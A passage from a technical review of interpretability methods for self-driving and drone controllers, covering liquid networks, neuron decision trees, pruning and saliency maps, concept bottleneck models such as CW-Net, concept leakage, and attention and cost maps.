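| Liquid, dense, 19 neurons | 0.661, 0.698 | 18%, 2% |
| CT-RNN, sparse, 19 neurons | 0.649, 0.630 | 20%, 8% |
| CT-RNN, sparse, 64 neurons | 0.568, 0.524 | 5%, 3% |
| CT-RNN, dense, 64 neurons | 0.395, 0.321 | 68%, 25% |

Sparse wiring made a clear difference to the CT-RNN but not to the liquid network. The dense liquid network had the same correlation as the sparse one in summer and a higher one in winter. So by this measure, a network can be readable without being sparse if it has liquid neurons.

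A network can also be more readable but less robust than another of similar size. The sparse CT-RNN with 64 neurons and the sparse liquid network have almost the same number of trainable parameters (1,828 and 1,833). The activity of the CT-RNN's neurons tracked the road less closely, yet under stronger noise the CT-RNN crashed less than half as often in summer. With weaker noise, neither network crashed.

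The standard deviation around these averages is about 0.3 for every network, so even in the liquid networks, the activity of some neurons tracks the road closely and that of others hardly at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can identify every neuron's role, at least from route maps.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) extended the comparison to nine types of recurrent neuron, using networks of 19 densely connected neurons. Its main candidates, called LRCs, have a second input-dependent quantity that acts like a cell membrane's electrical capacitance, speeding up or slowing down all of a neuron's changes together. One version, LRC-SA, also learns a separate response curve for each outgoing synapse.

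On a one-kilometre simulated drive, LRC-SA had a correlation of 0.645 in summer and 0.766 in winter, compared with 0.450 and 0.434 for an LSTM and 0.666 and 0.662 for the ordinary liquid network. Farsang and Grosu report that the LRCs' correlations are more than 1.5 times those of the other models, but this does not hold for the liquid network. The LRCs were no more readable than that network in summer, and their lead in winter rests on three training runs.

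Farsang and Grosu also gave the simpler types more neurons, so that all the networks would have about the same number of parameters. This made the simpler types less interpretable. They attribute this to a network with few neurons having to learn something more meaningful with each one. That explanation probably does not hold for every type, because their dense CT-RNN with 19 neurons had a correlation of 0.390 in summer, practically the same as the 0.395 of the dense 64-neuron version in the 2024 study.

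This correlation may not measure readability at all. The 2026 study uses the network's own steering output as the reference signal, so a network in which all 19 neurons copied the steering command would get a perfect score. Plotting those neurons would reveal no more than watching the steering wheel. A neuron that responded only to glare or a junction might explain a mistake much better, but it would score poorly because it is inactive in most bends.

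### Decision trees for single neurons

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measure readability in a way that would penalise such copies. They drive the simulated car and record each neuron's response together with quantities that people understand, such as the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. They then fit a decision tree for each neuron to predict its response from these quantities.

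A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one quantity with a threshold. Each complete path through the tree, such as "more than 20 centimetres right of the lane centre, and heading further right", represents a situation to which the neuron responds in a particular way. Wang and colleagues also train a classifier that infers the likely path from a neuron's response, for use on the road, where the car's exact position may be unknown.

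They calculate three scores from the trees. The variance score shows how much a neuron's response still varies within one path, so lower is better. The information gap compares neurons. Leaving out a correction for overlapping paths, it is

(1/K) × Σ_k [I(z_best; P_k) − I(z_next; P_k)] / H(P_k)

where K is the number of paths and I(z; P_k) is the mutual information between a neuron's response z and path P_k, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other. The formula subtracts the value for the second most informative neuron from that for the most informative one, then divides by the path's entropy H, a measure of how uncertain it is whether the path applies. If only one neuron responds when the car drifts right, the gap for that situation is large. If two neurons respond identically, it is about zero. The modularity score checks the reverse, whether each neuron is informative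 about one path only.

Wang and colleagues also count the paths per neuron, the conditions per path and the new terms a reader has to learn. They chose these counts because an earlier study with people had linked them closely to response time and satisfaction. The results for lane following were:

| Control network | Variance (lower is better) | Information gap (higher) | Modularity (higher) | Paths per neuron (lower) | Conditions per path (lower) | New terms (lower) |
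|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.012 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| GRU | 0.016 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| LSTM | 0.017 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.015 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| Closed-form liquid (CfC) | 0.019 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.007 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

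The neural circuit policy has by far the largest information gap, twice that of the LSTM, and the lowest variance. The GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, has the shortest explanations by all three measures, with the neural circuit policy close behind. Wang and colleagues' description of the neural circuit policy as best or comparable with the best is fair. In a simulated running task, the policy led on all six measures.

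The closed-form liquid network (CfC), which replaces the differential equation with a formula that software can evaluate directly, has the worst result on five measures and the second worst on the information gap. The two designs belong to the same family, so being "liquid" is evidently not enough to make a network's neurons easy to describe.

Engineers can check the trees against specific cases. One neuron in the driving network, for example, distinguished most finely between situations where the car was right of the lane centre, and the researchers could retrieve camera images that matched its different responses. In the running task, another neuron peaked when the simulated animal was about to trip, and Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

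Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the trees. Each tree describes a single moment, although recurrent neurons also respond to what happened earlier. Each tree can also use only the quantities that people chose to record. If a neuron responds to shadows that usually fall on the right side of the road, a tree based only on the car's position and heading may describe the neuron as responding to the car drifting right.

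The six measures share a problem with the route maps. None of them involves silencing a neuron, so a high score does not show that the steering depends on that neuron. The scores also do not measure whether a person could use the trees to predict what the car will do next.

### What the drone flights tested

Most published work with liquid networks on drones is about flying in unfamiliar conditions. In 2023, Chahine and colleagues flew drones with several types of recurrent network in settings that differed from the training data. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, report that closed-form liquid networks generalised best in those tests and also coped with moving backgrounds. The LSTM appeared to be the best of the other types.

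Quach and colleagues therefore compared these two types in a harder test, in which the networks learned only from synthetic images. The researchers built a photorealistic 3D model of an indoor flight room from 430 phone photos and added red and blue spheres. They then generated flights in which a simulated drone approached a sphere, stopped, and turned left for red or right for blue. The networks learned to imitate these flights.

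The liquid networks had 34 neurons and the LSTM was about 25 times larger, with just over 300,000 parameters. Both types received features from a convolutional network. The closed-form update for the liquid neurons is

x(t) = σ(−f × t) × g + [1 − σ(−f × t)] × h

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, t is the time since the last image, and f, g and h are the outputs of three small networks. The state moves from a mixture of g and h towards one of them at a rate set by f. Since t appears in the formula, the researchers could train a liquid network on images taken at irregular intervals, which an LSTM cannot handle.

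| Where the drone flew | Liquid, irregular intervals | Liquid, 3 images a second | LSTM, 3 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic flight room, first sphere | 96% | 79% | 72% |
| Real flight room | 75% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Outdoor lawn | 50% | not tested | 0% |

The table gives the share of successful manoeuvres, out of 100 in the synthetic room and 40 in each real setting. The two right-hand columns are the fairer comparison because those networks trained at the same image rate. The liquid network lost much less of its performance than the LSTM in the move to a real drone. The outdoor results reflect both the type of network and the better training data, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The best liquid network also completed a course of five targets in a row outdoors.

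These success rates are impressive for such a small controller, but they measure robustness and do not explain why a drone made a particular turn. As in the car, the 34 neurons depend on unnamed convolutional features. The drones also used closed-form neurons, which Wang and colleagues found the hardest type to describe in driving. The 2020 evidence about readable neurons therefore may not apply to these aircraft.

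Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, come closer to an explanation. Their drone avoids obstacles using LiDAR, and its controller has 32 liquid units that follow

dh/dt = ω × (κ − h) − λ × h

Here h is the state of a unit, κ is a target computed from the current scene and h, and ω is how strongly h moves towards κ. The forgetting rate λ pulls h towards zero, which erases old information. The sensor data determine λ at each moment, and the time constant is 1/(ω + λ).

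Huang and colleagues coloured a drone's flight path by the forgetting rate. The rate stayed low while the drone went around a large obstacle, then jumped after the drone had passed it. They interpret the low rate as holding a consistent course during the manoeuvre, and the jump as clearing the memory afterwards. The forgetting rate is a good candidate for a built-in explanation, because it has a defined function in the equation and the commands depend on it.

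However, the plot shows only one flight, and the experiments do not test the interpretation directly. A version trained without the forgetting term stayed nearly as safe but flew much more slowly, so the term is useful for fast flight, but this does not show that the jump had the proposed effect at that moment. Testing that would require holding λ low as the drone passes the obstacle and seeing whether it keeps turning for too long.

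Huang and colleagues mainly tested how the controller handles timing. When they cut the control rate in simulation from 30 to 5 updates a second, the drone completed 12 of 20 flights. It completed 5 when the controller assumed the usual interval between updates, and an LSTM failed completely. An ordinary closed-form liquid network completed 10, so most of the advantage over the LSTM seems to come from tracking elapsed time rather than from the new equation. On a real drone, the controller completed all 20 indoor flights at 2 metres per second without a collision. It was substantially worse at avoiding fast-moving obstacles.

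### Pruning a traffic-sign classifier

Pruning removes part of a conventional network. Suwal and colleagues tested whether pruning improves the saliency maps of traffic-sign classifiers. They trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on two datasets. LISA has 7,855 labelled American signs in 47 classes, and GTSRB has more than 50,000 images of German signs in 43 classes.

They pruned in three ways. L1 pruning removed individual weights within each layer, 19% of the total. Global pruning removed the least important 20% of weights across the whole network. Layered pruning removed 10% as complete structures such as filters. They pruned some networks before training and others afterwards, with or without 50 further rounds of training to repair the damage, which is called fine-tuning. Accuracy in per cent was:

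| Pruning method | LISA, pruned before training | LISA, pruned afterwards | LISA, pruned afterwards and fine-tuned | GTSRB, pruned afterwards and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| L1 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 99.9 |
| Global | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 99.9 |
| Layered | 91.3 | 93.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |

Pruning cost about two to three percentage points on LISA even after fine-tuning. On GTSRB, L1 and global pruning cost nothing.

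The team then made maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and tested their faithfulness with ROAD. On LISA, removing the highest-scoring pixels generally reduced accuracy faster for the pruned networks than for the unpruned one. The exception, with plain gradients, was the network given layered pruning before training. On GTSRB, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped, so the benefit appeared only on LISA.

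Even on LISA, the pruned network's steeper curve may mean that its maps are more faithful, or that the network is more fragile and loses accuracy faster whichever pixels are removed. Removing randomly chosen pixels from each network's inputs would help to distinguish these explanations. Without that test, the result is encouraging but does not establish that pruning improves faithfulness.

The Gini scores that Suwal and colleagues report also do not support their claim that pruning makes saliency maps sparser, meaning more concentrated. On LISA, the scores of networks pruned after training were within 0.01 of the unpruned network's, while those of networks pruned before training were 0.04 to 0.25 lower, so the maps were more spread out. On GTSRB, the scores were unchanged or fell by up to 0.04. ResNet-18, a second type of network, showed small changes in both directions on LISA.

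The researchers acknowledge later in the paper that the scores show no drastic increase. They argue that the pruned networks' maps trace the outline of the pedestrian on a warning sign more clearly, an improvement the index does not capture. That may be true, but a clear outline is weak evidence of improvement, since an edge detector would also produce one.

The study cites contrary evidence from Tan (2024), who removed the least important neurons from a trained network and did not retrain it. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the explanations of them could collapse.

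The braking function shows how this can happen. A network can compute min(1, a + b) with two neurons, one that outputs a + b and another that outputs any excess over 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives the capped braking command. Suppose the car brakes whenever the command is above 0.5. An engineer who looks only at whether the car brakes will conclude that the second neuron is useless, because removing it never changes the decision.

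With a pedestrian and a crosswalk in full view, the original network's plain gradient is 0 for both cues. Removing that neuron changes the command from 1 to 2 and both gradients to 1. The car still brakes, but the saliency map, which was blank, now highlights both cues. Each map is correct for its own network, because the two networks compute different functions that lead to the same decision here. If a manufacturer prunes a network to fit it into a car, engineers therefore need to recompute and retest its explanations.

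## Can a planner be made to decide through concepts people know?

Engineers who inspect a liquid network have to work out after training what each neuron responds to, but a concept bottleneck lets them choose beforehand what each neuron in one layer will represent. They list properties with familiar names, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "close to cyclist", and train each neuron in that layer to indicate one property. Later layers receive only that layer's output.

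### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into concept values ĉ = g(x), one for each named property. The function f then turns these values into the output ŷ. The braking function min(1, a + b) could serve as f, since it calculates a braking command from the evidence for a pedestrian and a crosswalk. A car would also need g, a network that finds this evidence in the camera image.

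The training examples need labels for the concepts c as well as the correct output y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the output:

- Independent training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c) and fits f to the true concepts by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
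- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary end-to-end model, and nothing in training makes its neurons match the concepts they are named after.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy in the two tasks Koh and colleagues tried, neither of which was driving. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 with joint training and 0.441 for a standard network. The second was telling 200 bird species apart, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The jointly trained model got 19.9% of the photos wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and 24.0% for independent training.

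The main attraction is that an engineer can overwrite a concept value and run f again. To test whether a car would still brake without the pedestrian, the engineer can set that value to 0 instead of editing an image. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues stress that such an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the world. They also expect no meaningful results from it when the predicted concepts are inaccurate. In an X-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

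A network can also predict concepts as a side task while its decision comes directly from the image, so overwriting a concept has no effect on the decision. A dashboard showing the predicted concepts could look the same whether or not the decision depends on them.

### From prototypes to CW-Net

CW-Net, the concept layer for an already trained planner, has a predecessor called the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which used examples instead of named concepts. A person picks typical situations, called prototypes, to represent the possible actions. For example, a view of a left-hand bend might represent a left turn. The network compares its inner representation of the current situation with those of the prototypes, and the similarities determine how strongly it favours each action. The reader learns which prototype the current situation resembles but has to guess in what respect, and a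 concept name removes some of that guessing.

Kenny and colleagues fitted CW-Net to a planner made by Motional, a robotaxi company. The wrapped planner works in four steps:

1. The planner proposes a set of candidate paths τ_1, τ_2 and so on, 146 in the 2024 preprint.
2. It turns the scene x and each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers without names: z_i = e(x, τ_i).
3. A concept classifier, the first new part, turns the embedding into concept values: c_i = g(z_i).
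4. A new reward layer scores the path from its concept values: r_i = r(c_i). The planner picks the path with the highest score.

The original planner calculated the reward directly from the embedding. Its weights for proposing and embedding paths stay frozen, and training adjusts only the concept classifier and the new reward layer. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million scenes with several labelled concepts each. Training also taught CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before.

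A score based on concepts alone can rank one path above another only if their concept values differ. A path that gives a cyclist plenty of room and one that passes close by should differ in "close to cyclist". But many of the 146 candidates presumably differ in ways that no concept describes, such as braking a fraction of a second later. If each concept could only be 0 or 1, such paths would tie. Graded values let the reward layer separate them, but they also let through information unrelated to the concept's name.

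### Good driving with unreliable concepts

In simulation, the wrapped planner's driving metrics stayed within 1% of the original's. The Nature version, published on 2 September 2026, also supports the conclusion that the loss in driving performance is small. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, reports a difference of less than 1% from leading driving algorithms.

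The concept classifier did much worse. In the preprint, its average accuracy was 54%, with a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. It caught about three-quarters of the cases where a concept applied, but about three in four of its detections were wrong. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.31.

An accuracy of 54% is weaker than it sounds. If a single concept had exactly these figures, it would apply about 16% of the time, so always answering "absent" would be right 84% of the time. The classifier was evidently tuned to err towards false alarms, which may suit a safety display but makes any one reading hard to trust. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the Nature version still show classification errors.

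The planner drives as well as before even though its concepts are so often wrong. Good driving scores are compatible with two possible explanations. The first is harmless and may partly account for the result. Accuracy depends on the threshold above which a value counts as "present", but the reward layer uses the value itself. If pedestrians usually raise a value from 0.6 to 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 produces many false alarms, although the values still separate scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them. The second, more worrying possibility is that the values carry driving information that the concept names don't cover.

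### Three tests on a track

Motional installed CW-Net in a robotaxi and ran it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov says the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps that the explanations could help reveal.

The test with parked cars used a variant of the architecture in which the original planner drove the car and the concept classifier only ran in parallel, as the preprint discloses in a footnote and its supplementary material. Setting all the displayed concepts to zero would therefore have left the car's path unchanged. This test can show whether displaying concepts helps a driver understand the car, but it tests post-hoc explanation and provides no evidence that a car can decide through concepts.

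In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone provides good evidence against the driver's theory but weaker evidence for the other theory, since the car might have stopped for something that the driver didn't mention and the list of concepts didn't include. The architecture lets engineers test the second theory more directly by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate path and checking whether the planner picks one that keeps moving. If it does, the concept value was necessary for the stop, but engineers would still have to find out what in the scene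 had raised it.

In the third test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value of the "close to cyclist" concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and that a backup system had overridden them by braking.

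Accounts of this test differ on what went wrong. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". According to The Rundown, the car's perception system did detect the cyclist, but the experimental planner had no inputs for cyclists. This fits Tomov's account that the car as a whole detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not use that detection in its decisions.

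The low value was a useful warning, but it did not identify the fault. A planner that receives no data on cyclists will tend to give a low value whether or not one is nearby, so a low value could mean either that there was no cyclist or that the planner had no data on cyclists. The driver could tell which only by seeing the cyclist. An engineer could also have found the fault without CW-Net by checking the list of planner inputs, but would have had to think of checking it.

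### Did the explanations help people?

In the preprint's online study, 120 participants rated how far they agreed with a mistaken view of the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. This is a large difference, but almost any competing explanation might make people doubt their first guess. Showing some participants a plausible concept picked at random could test how much the content of the explanations mattered.

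The Nature version reports an online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Nine experts are too few to say much about how experts differ from other people. The paper also reports a separate study of situational awareness with 99 people who had passed attention checks. That study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a fairer comparison than no information at all. The Rundown reports that people predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

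MIT News describes the online studies as simulations that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person drove the car while Motional made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so CW-Net's concepts did not cause the car's movements in those recordings. The concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" helps people anticipate braking whether a network or a human is driving. Better predictions therefore show that the concepts are informative about traffic, but not that they reveal how a planner decides.

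None of these studies measured crashes or whether a safety driver takes over in time. According to The Rundown, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept that the team tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. It also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them.

### How far causal faithfulness reaches

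Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". In the main architecture, this is true of the step from concept values to a path's score. The reward layer takes those values as input, so overwriting one and recalculating the scores shows exactly how that change affects the planner's choice. Few saliency maps allow a comparable test, because a map is not part of the calculation it explains.

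Tomov goes further, saying, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test contradicts this, because the backup system braked while the planner's concepts pointed to a different path. The explanation is faithful to the planner, which is only one part of the car. A display meant to explain the car's behaviour would also have to show when another system has taken over.

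The guarantee also doesn't cover how the scene becomes a concept value. The frozen planner's layers, which produce the embedding, are as opaque as before, and the concept classifier adds more opaque layers. In the cone test, an engineer could trace the stop to "approaching stopped vehicle" but no further. The Rundown likewise notes that a concept can faithfully expose a mistaken internal representation.

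Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to find which pixels influenced each concept in models that identify birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" did not mark the leg. They acknowledge that the saliency methods may be at fault, but the training data also make the result plausible, because all birds of a species shared the same concept labels. A network could therefore get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

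A driving network can take similar shortcuts. If cyclists in the training data usually appear beside cycle lanes, a classifier can learn to raise the value of "close to cyclist" when it detects an empty cycle lane. Motional's planner had no inputs for cyclists, so its cyclist value must have responded to indirect evidence of this kind. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by moving or removing objects in recorded scenes and measuring changes in the concept value instead of the path. The built-in explanation then depends on a post-hoc one for the step from inputs to concepts.

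### What a graded value can carry

Even an accurate concept can mean more than its name. Suppose a network has one concept, "pedestrian", and learns from human drivers who brake at full strength for people stepping off the kerb and at 0.4 for people waiting on it. The labels don't distinguish the two groups. In joint training, the network can still get every case right by giving a pedestrian value of 1 to people stepping off the kerb, 0.8 to people waiting and 0 to an empty road, then calculating

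braking = max(0, 3ĉ − 2)

This gives 1, 0.4 and 0, as required. The concept also appears perfect, since 0.8 and 1 both count as "present". A person reading the display would take 0.8 for slight uncertainty about whether anyone is there, but it means that someone is waiting. If the safety driver corrected the value to 1 because there certainly is a pedestrian, the car would brake at full strength for a person standing still.

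Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information I. A predicted concept ĉ_i leaks information about the task if

I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y)

so that the prediction reveals more about the correct output y than the true concept c_i does. Concepts can also leak information about each other. In one demonstration, the correct output was "concept 1 or concept 2", which is the braking function with each cue either fully present or absent. When training put little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), the value of concept 1 strongly predicted both concept 2 and the output. In a car trained like this, the "pedestrian" value could be high at an empty crosswalk.

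Evidence of leakage is strongest where the true concepts are known to be insufficient. Margeloiu and colleagues trained X-ray models with a single concept each. With joint training, the errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for models given the true value of the same concept. The jointly trained models could do better only if their concept predictions carried information beyond the concept itself.

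Concept values can carry information beyond the concepts themselves even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using a set of digits that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept values. Every true concept label was "absent", so the labels could not help and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The first network had not been trained on the odd-even task, but its graded values depended on how closely each digit resembled a four or a five, which partly indicated whether the digit was odd or even.

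This result makes leakage likely in CW-Net, whichever way its two new parts were trained. Driving also depends on far more than a short list of concepts can express. One would expect good driving despite poor concept accuracy if the reward layer relied on information beyond the concepts, but such driving does not prove that it does. An engineer could test this by giving the reward layer thresholded concepts, or the true labels, and counting how often the planner picks a different path.

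### Closing the leak, or keeping it

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, combined with independent training, rules out leakage by definition, according to Parisini and colleagues. In the pedestrian example, 0.8 and 1 both become 1, so the car can no longer tell waiting people from those stepping off the kerb. If both groups are equally common, braking at 0.7 for everyone minimises the squared error. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, because a shape that is 51% likely to be a pedestrian gets the same value as one that is 99% likely.

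*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to keep the uncertainty about the concepts. Its method runs the concept network many times, switching off different neurons at random, and rounds the concepts in each run before averaging them. On data whose concepts were irrelevant by design, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected without leakage. Averaging the unrounded values instead brought the leakage back.

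Rounding may not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal of information about the data. A classifier's mistakes can also carry information. If it wrongly reports a cyclist mainly on wet roads, the rounded value gives the reward layer information about the weather. CW-Net's error rates in the preprint make this a practical concern.

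Other remedies change the training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains the concept layer to discard information beyond the concepts. Some designs instead represent each concept with a list of numbers, called a concept embedding. This improves accuracy, but Parisini and colleagues found that the lists leak information about the task and about other concepts. Correcting a concept is also harder in a model that learns its concepts without labels. Such concepts never have yes-or-no values, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out, so an intervention has to replace an activation.

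Low leakage scores can also be misleading. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable with the true concepts. A model can leak and still stay below this limit if its concepts are poor enough. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero on two leakage measures because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. A low score therefore means little without a check that changing the concepts changes the decision.

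Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to abolish leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore information that it needs. The proposed alternative is to let the model use extra information but train it to respond properly when someone corrects its concepts. Training adds a penalty for errors made with all concepts set to their true values:

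L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer's output after the correction, including any extra information that the correction leaves in place.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds, using a model with only 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons. It identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and predicted the concepts about as accurately. It also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts weighted most heavily for each species in the model without leakage were also among the top five of the leaky model's 522 neurons. Two training runs of the model without leakage had 4.5 in common.

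This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts much as a strict one does. It does not show that those concepts account for the decision, because the 25-point gain in accuracy probably came from the unlabelled neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations from a leaky model are partial, but points out that a strict model's explanations are also partial when its list of concepts is incomplete.

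How much of a planner's decision is unexplained matters more than whether any of it is. A developer who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" can use a partial explanation to choose the next experiment, as Motional's team did with the cone. A crash investigator needs to know whether the named concepts were enough to produce the path the car took. They were enough if the planner picks the same path with the extra, unnamed information removed. Otherwise, the cause lies at least partly in something the displayed concepts didn't cover.

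## Do attention maps, intermediate outputs and stated reasons count as built-in explanations?

CW-Net's main design uses the concepts it displays to compute its decision. Other driving models display an attention map, a list of detected objects or a written reason, and their developers often call them explainable because of it. Such a display is a built-in explanation only if the model computes its decision from what is displayed.

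### Attention maps

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added attention, a step that weights parts of the input, to a steering network. Convolutional layers turned each camera image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, with a list of 64 features x_i for each location. A small network then gave each location a score s_i, using its features and the memory of a recurrent network. The attention weights were

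α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

so they were all positive and added up to 1. The network multiplied each location's features by its weight and calculated the steering command from the products α_i x_i and its memory. An attention map shows the 200 weights, enlarged to the size of the image.

Unlike most saliency maps, an attention map shows numbers that the network itself used. Adding attention also did not make steering less accurate. On one dataset, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 to 2.58 degrees without it.

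Kim and Canny tested which regions highlighted by the attention map affected the steering predictions. They grouped the regions into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image, and dropped from the map every blob whose removal did not make the predictions worse. This eliminated 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another. Their explanation is that the attention step has to pass on anything that might be relevant, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers determine whether it is.

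Some of the dropped blobs may have influenced the steering, because hiding one blob at a time misses redundant cues. The test also measured accuracy, so it would drop a blob that misled the network, because hiding that blob would improve the predictions.

The case for treating attention weights as explanations is that they are part of the calculation, and a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The main objection is that a location's contribution also depends on its feature value. Suppose the sky has a weight of 0.9 and a feature value of 0.5, while a pedestrian has a weight of 0.1 and a feature value of 10. The attention map shows the sky nine times brighter than the pedestrian, but the sky contributes 0.45 and the pedestrian contributes 1. A location's features also depend on the surrounding image, because the convolutional filters overlap.

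Another objection is that networks with very different maps can predict about equally well. Kim and Canny trained three versions of their network with different penalties for narrow attention. The maps widened as the penalty grew, but the errors stayed close (2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees). Defenders can reply that these were three different networks, and each map may accurately describe its own network. That reply seems sound to the extent that the networks worked differently, but it does not answer the objection about contributions.

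Attention maps can also be hard to read. In *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), adding ordinary attention to the driving network ChauffeurNet produced vague maps that did not make the network easier to interpret. Patapati and colleagues' model uses the next waypoint to weight patches of the camera image and the road map. Replacing this attention step with concatenation lowered the success rate from 95% to 92%, so the step helps the car drive. However, an 11-billion-parameter language model processes the step's output before the car gets a steering command, and the attention map does not show what happens there.

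An attention map is at most part of a built-in explanation, because the model computes its decision from the weighted features and the map shows only the weights. The map is more useful if the model has no other path from image to decision and if masking the bright regions changes the decision, but masking is itself a post-hoc method.

### Detected objects, forecasts and cost maps

The object list in a modular stack is a built-in explanation of the plan, because an engineer can delete a pedestrian from the list and rerun the planner to see whether the plan changes.

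Kim and Canny describe an early learned system with a similar bottleneck. Its network reduced the image to a few quantities, such as lane curvature and the distance to the car ahead, and a simple controller turned these into a steering angle. They report that the bottleneck worsened control accuracy by 40% or more and limited the vocabulary available for explanations.

Later planners can avoid that loss by reading hidden features as well as the readable outputs. Let h be the hidden features that the network computes from the sensors:

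objects = d(h), path = p(h, objects)

The function p may use only h and ignore the object list. Suppose h contains the pedestrian evidence a and the crosswalk evidence b from the braking example. The display lists a pedestrian when a is above 0.5, but the planner calculates braking from h as min(1, a + b). With a = 1, the display correctly shows a pedestrian and the car brakes, but deleting the pedestrian from the list would not release the brakes. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the car brakes fully even though the list is empty.

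Developers decode position and speed from the hidden state of SkyDreamer, the racing-drone model. These readouts can be accurate even if the motor commands do not depend on them.

A cost map brings the readable part closer to the decision. The network gives every place on the road a cost c at each future moment, and the planner adds up the costs along each candidate path τ:

C(τ) = Σ_t c(τ_t, t)

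The planner then picks the path with the lowest total cost. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* lists a 2019 example, *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*. If driving straight on passes through costs of 0, 1 and 9, for a total of 10, and braking totals 3, the car brakes. If an engineer lowers the 9 to 1, driving straight on totals 2 and the planner picks it, so the car would not have braked without the high cost.

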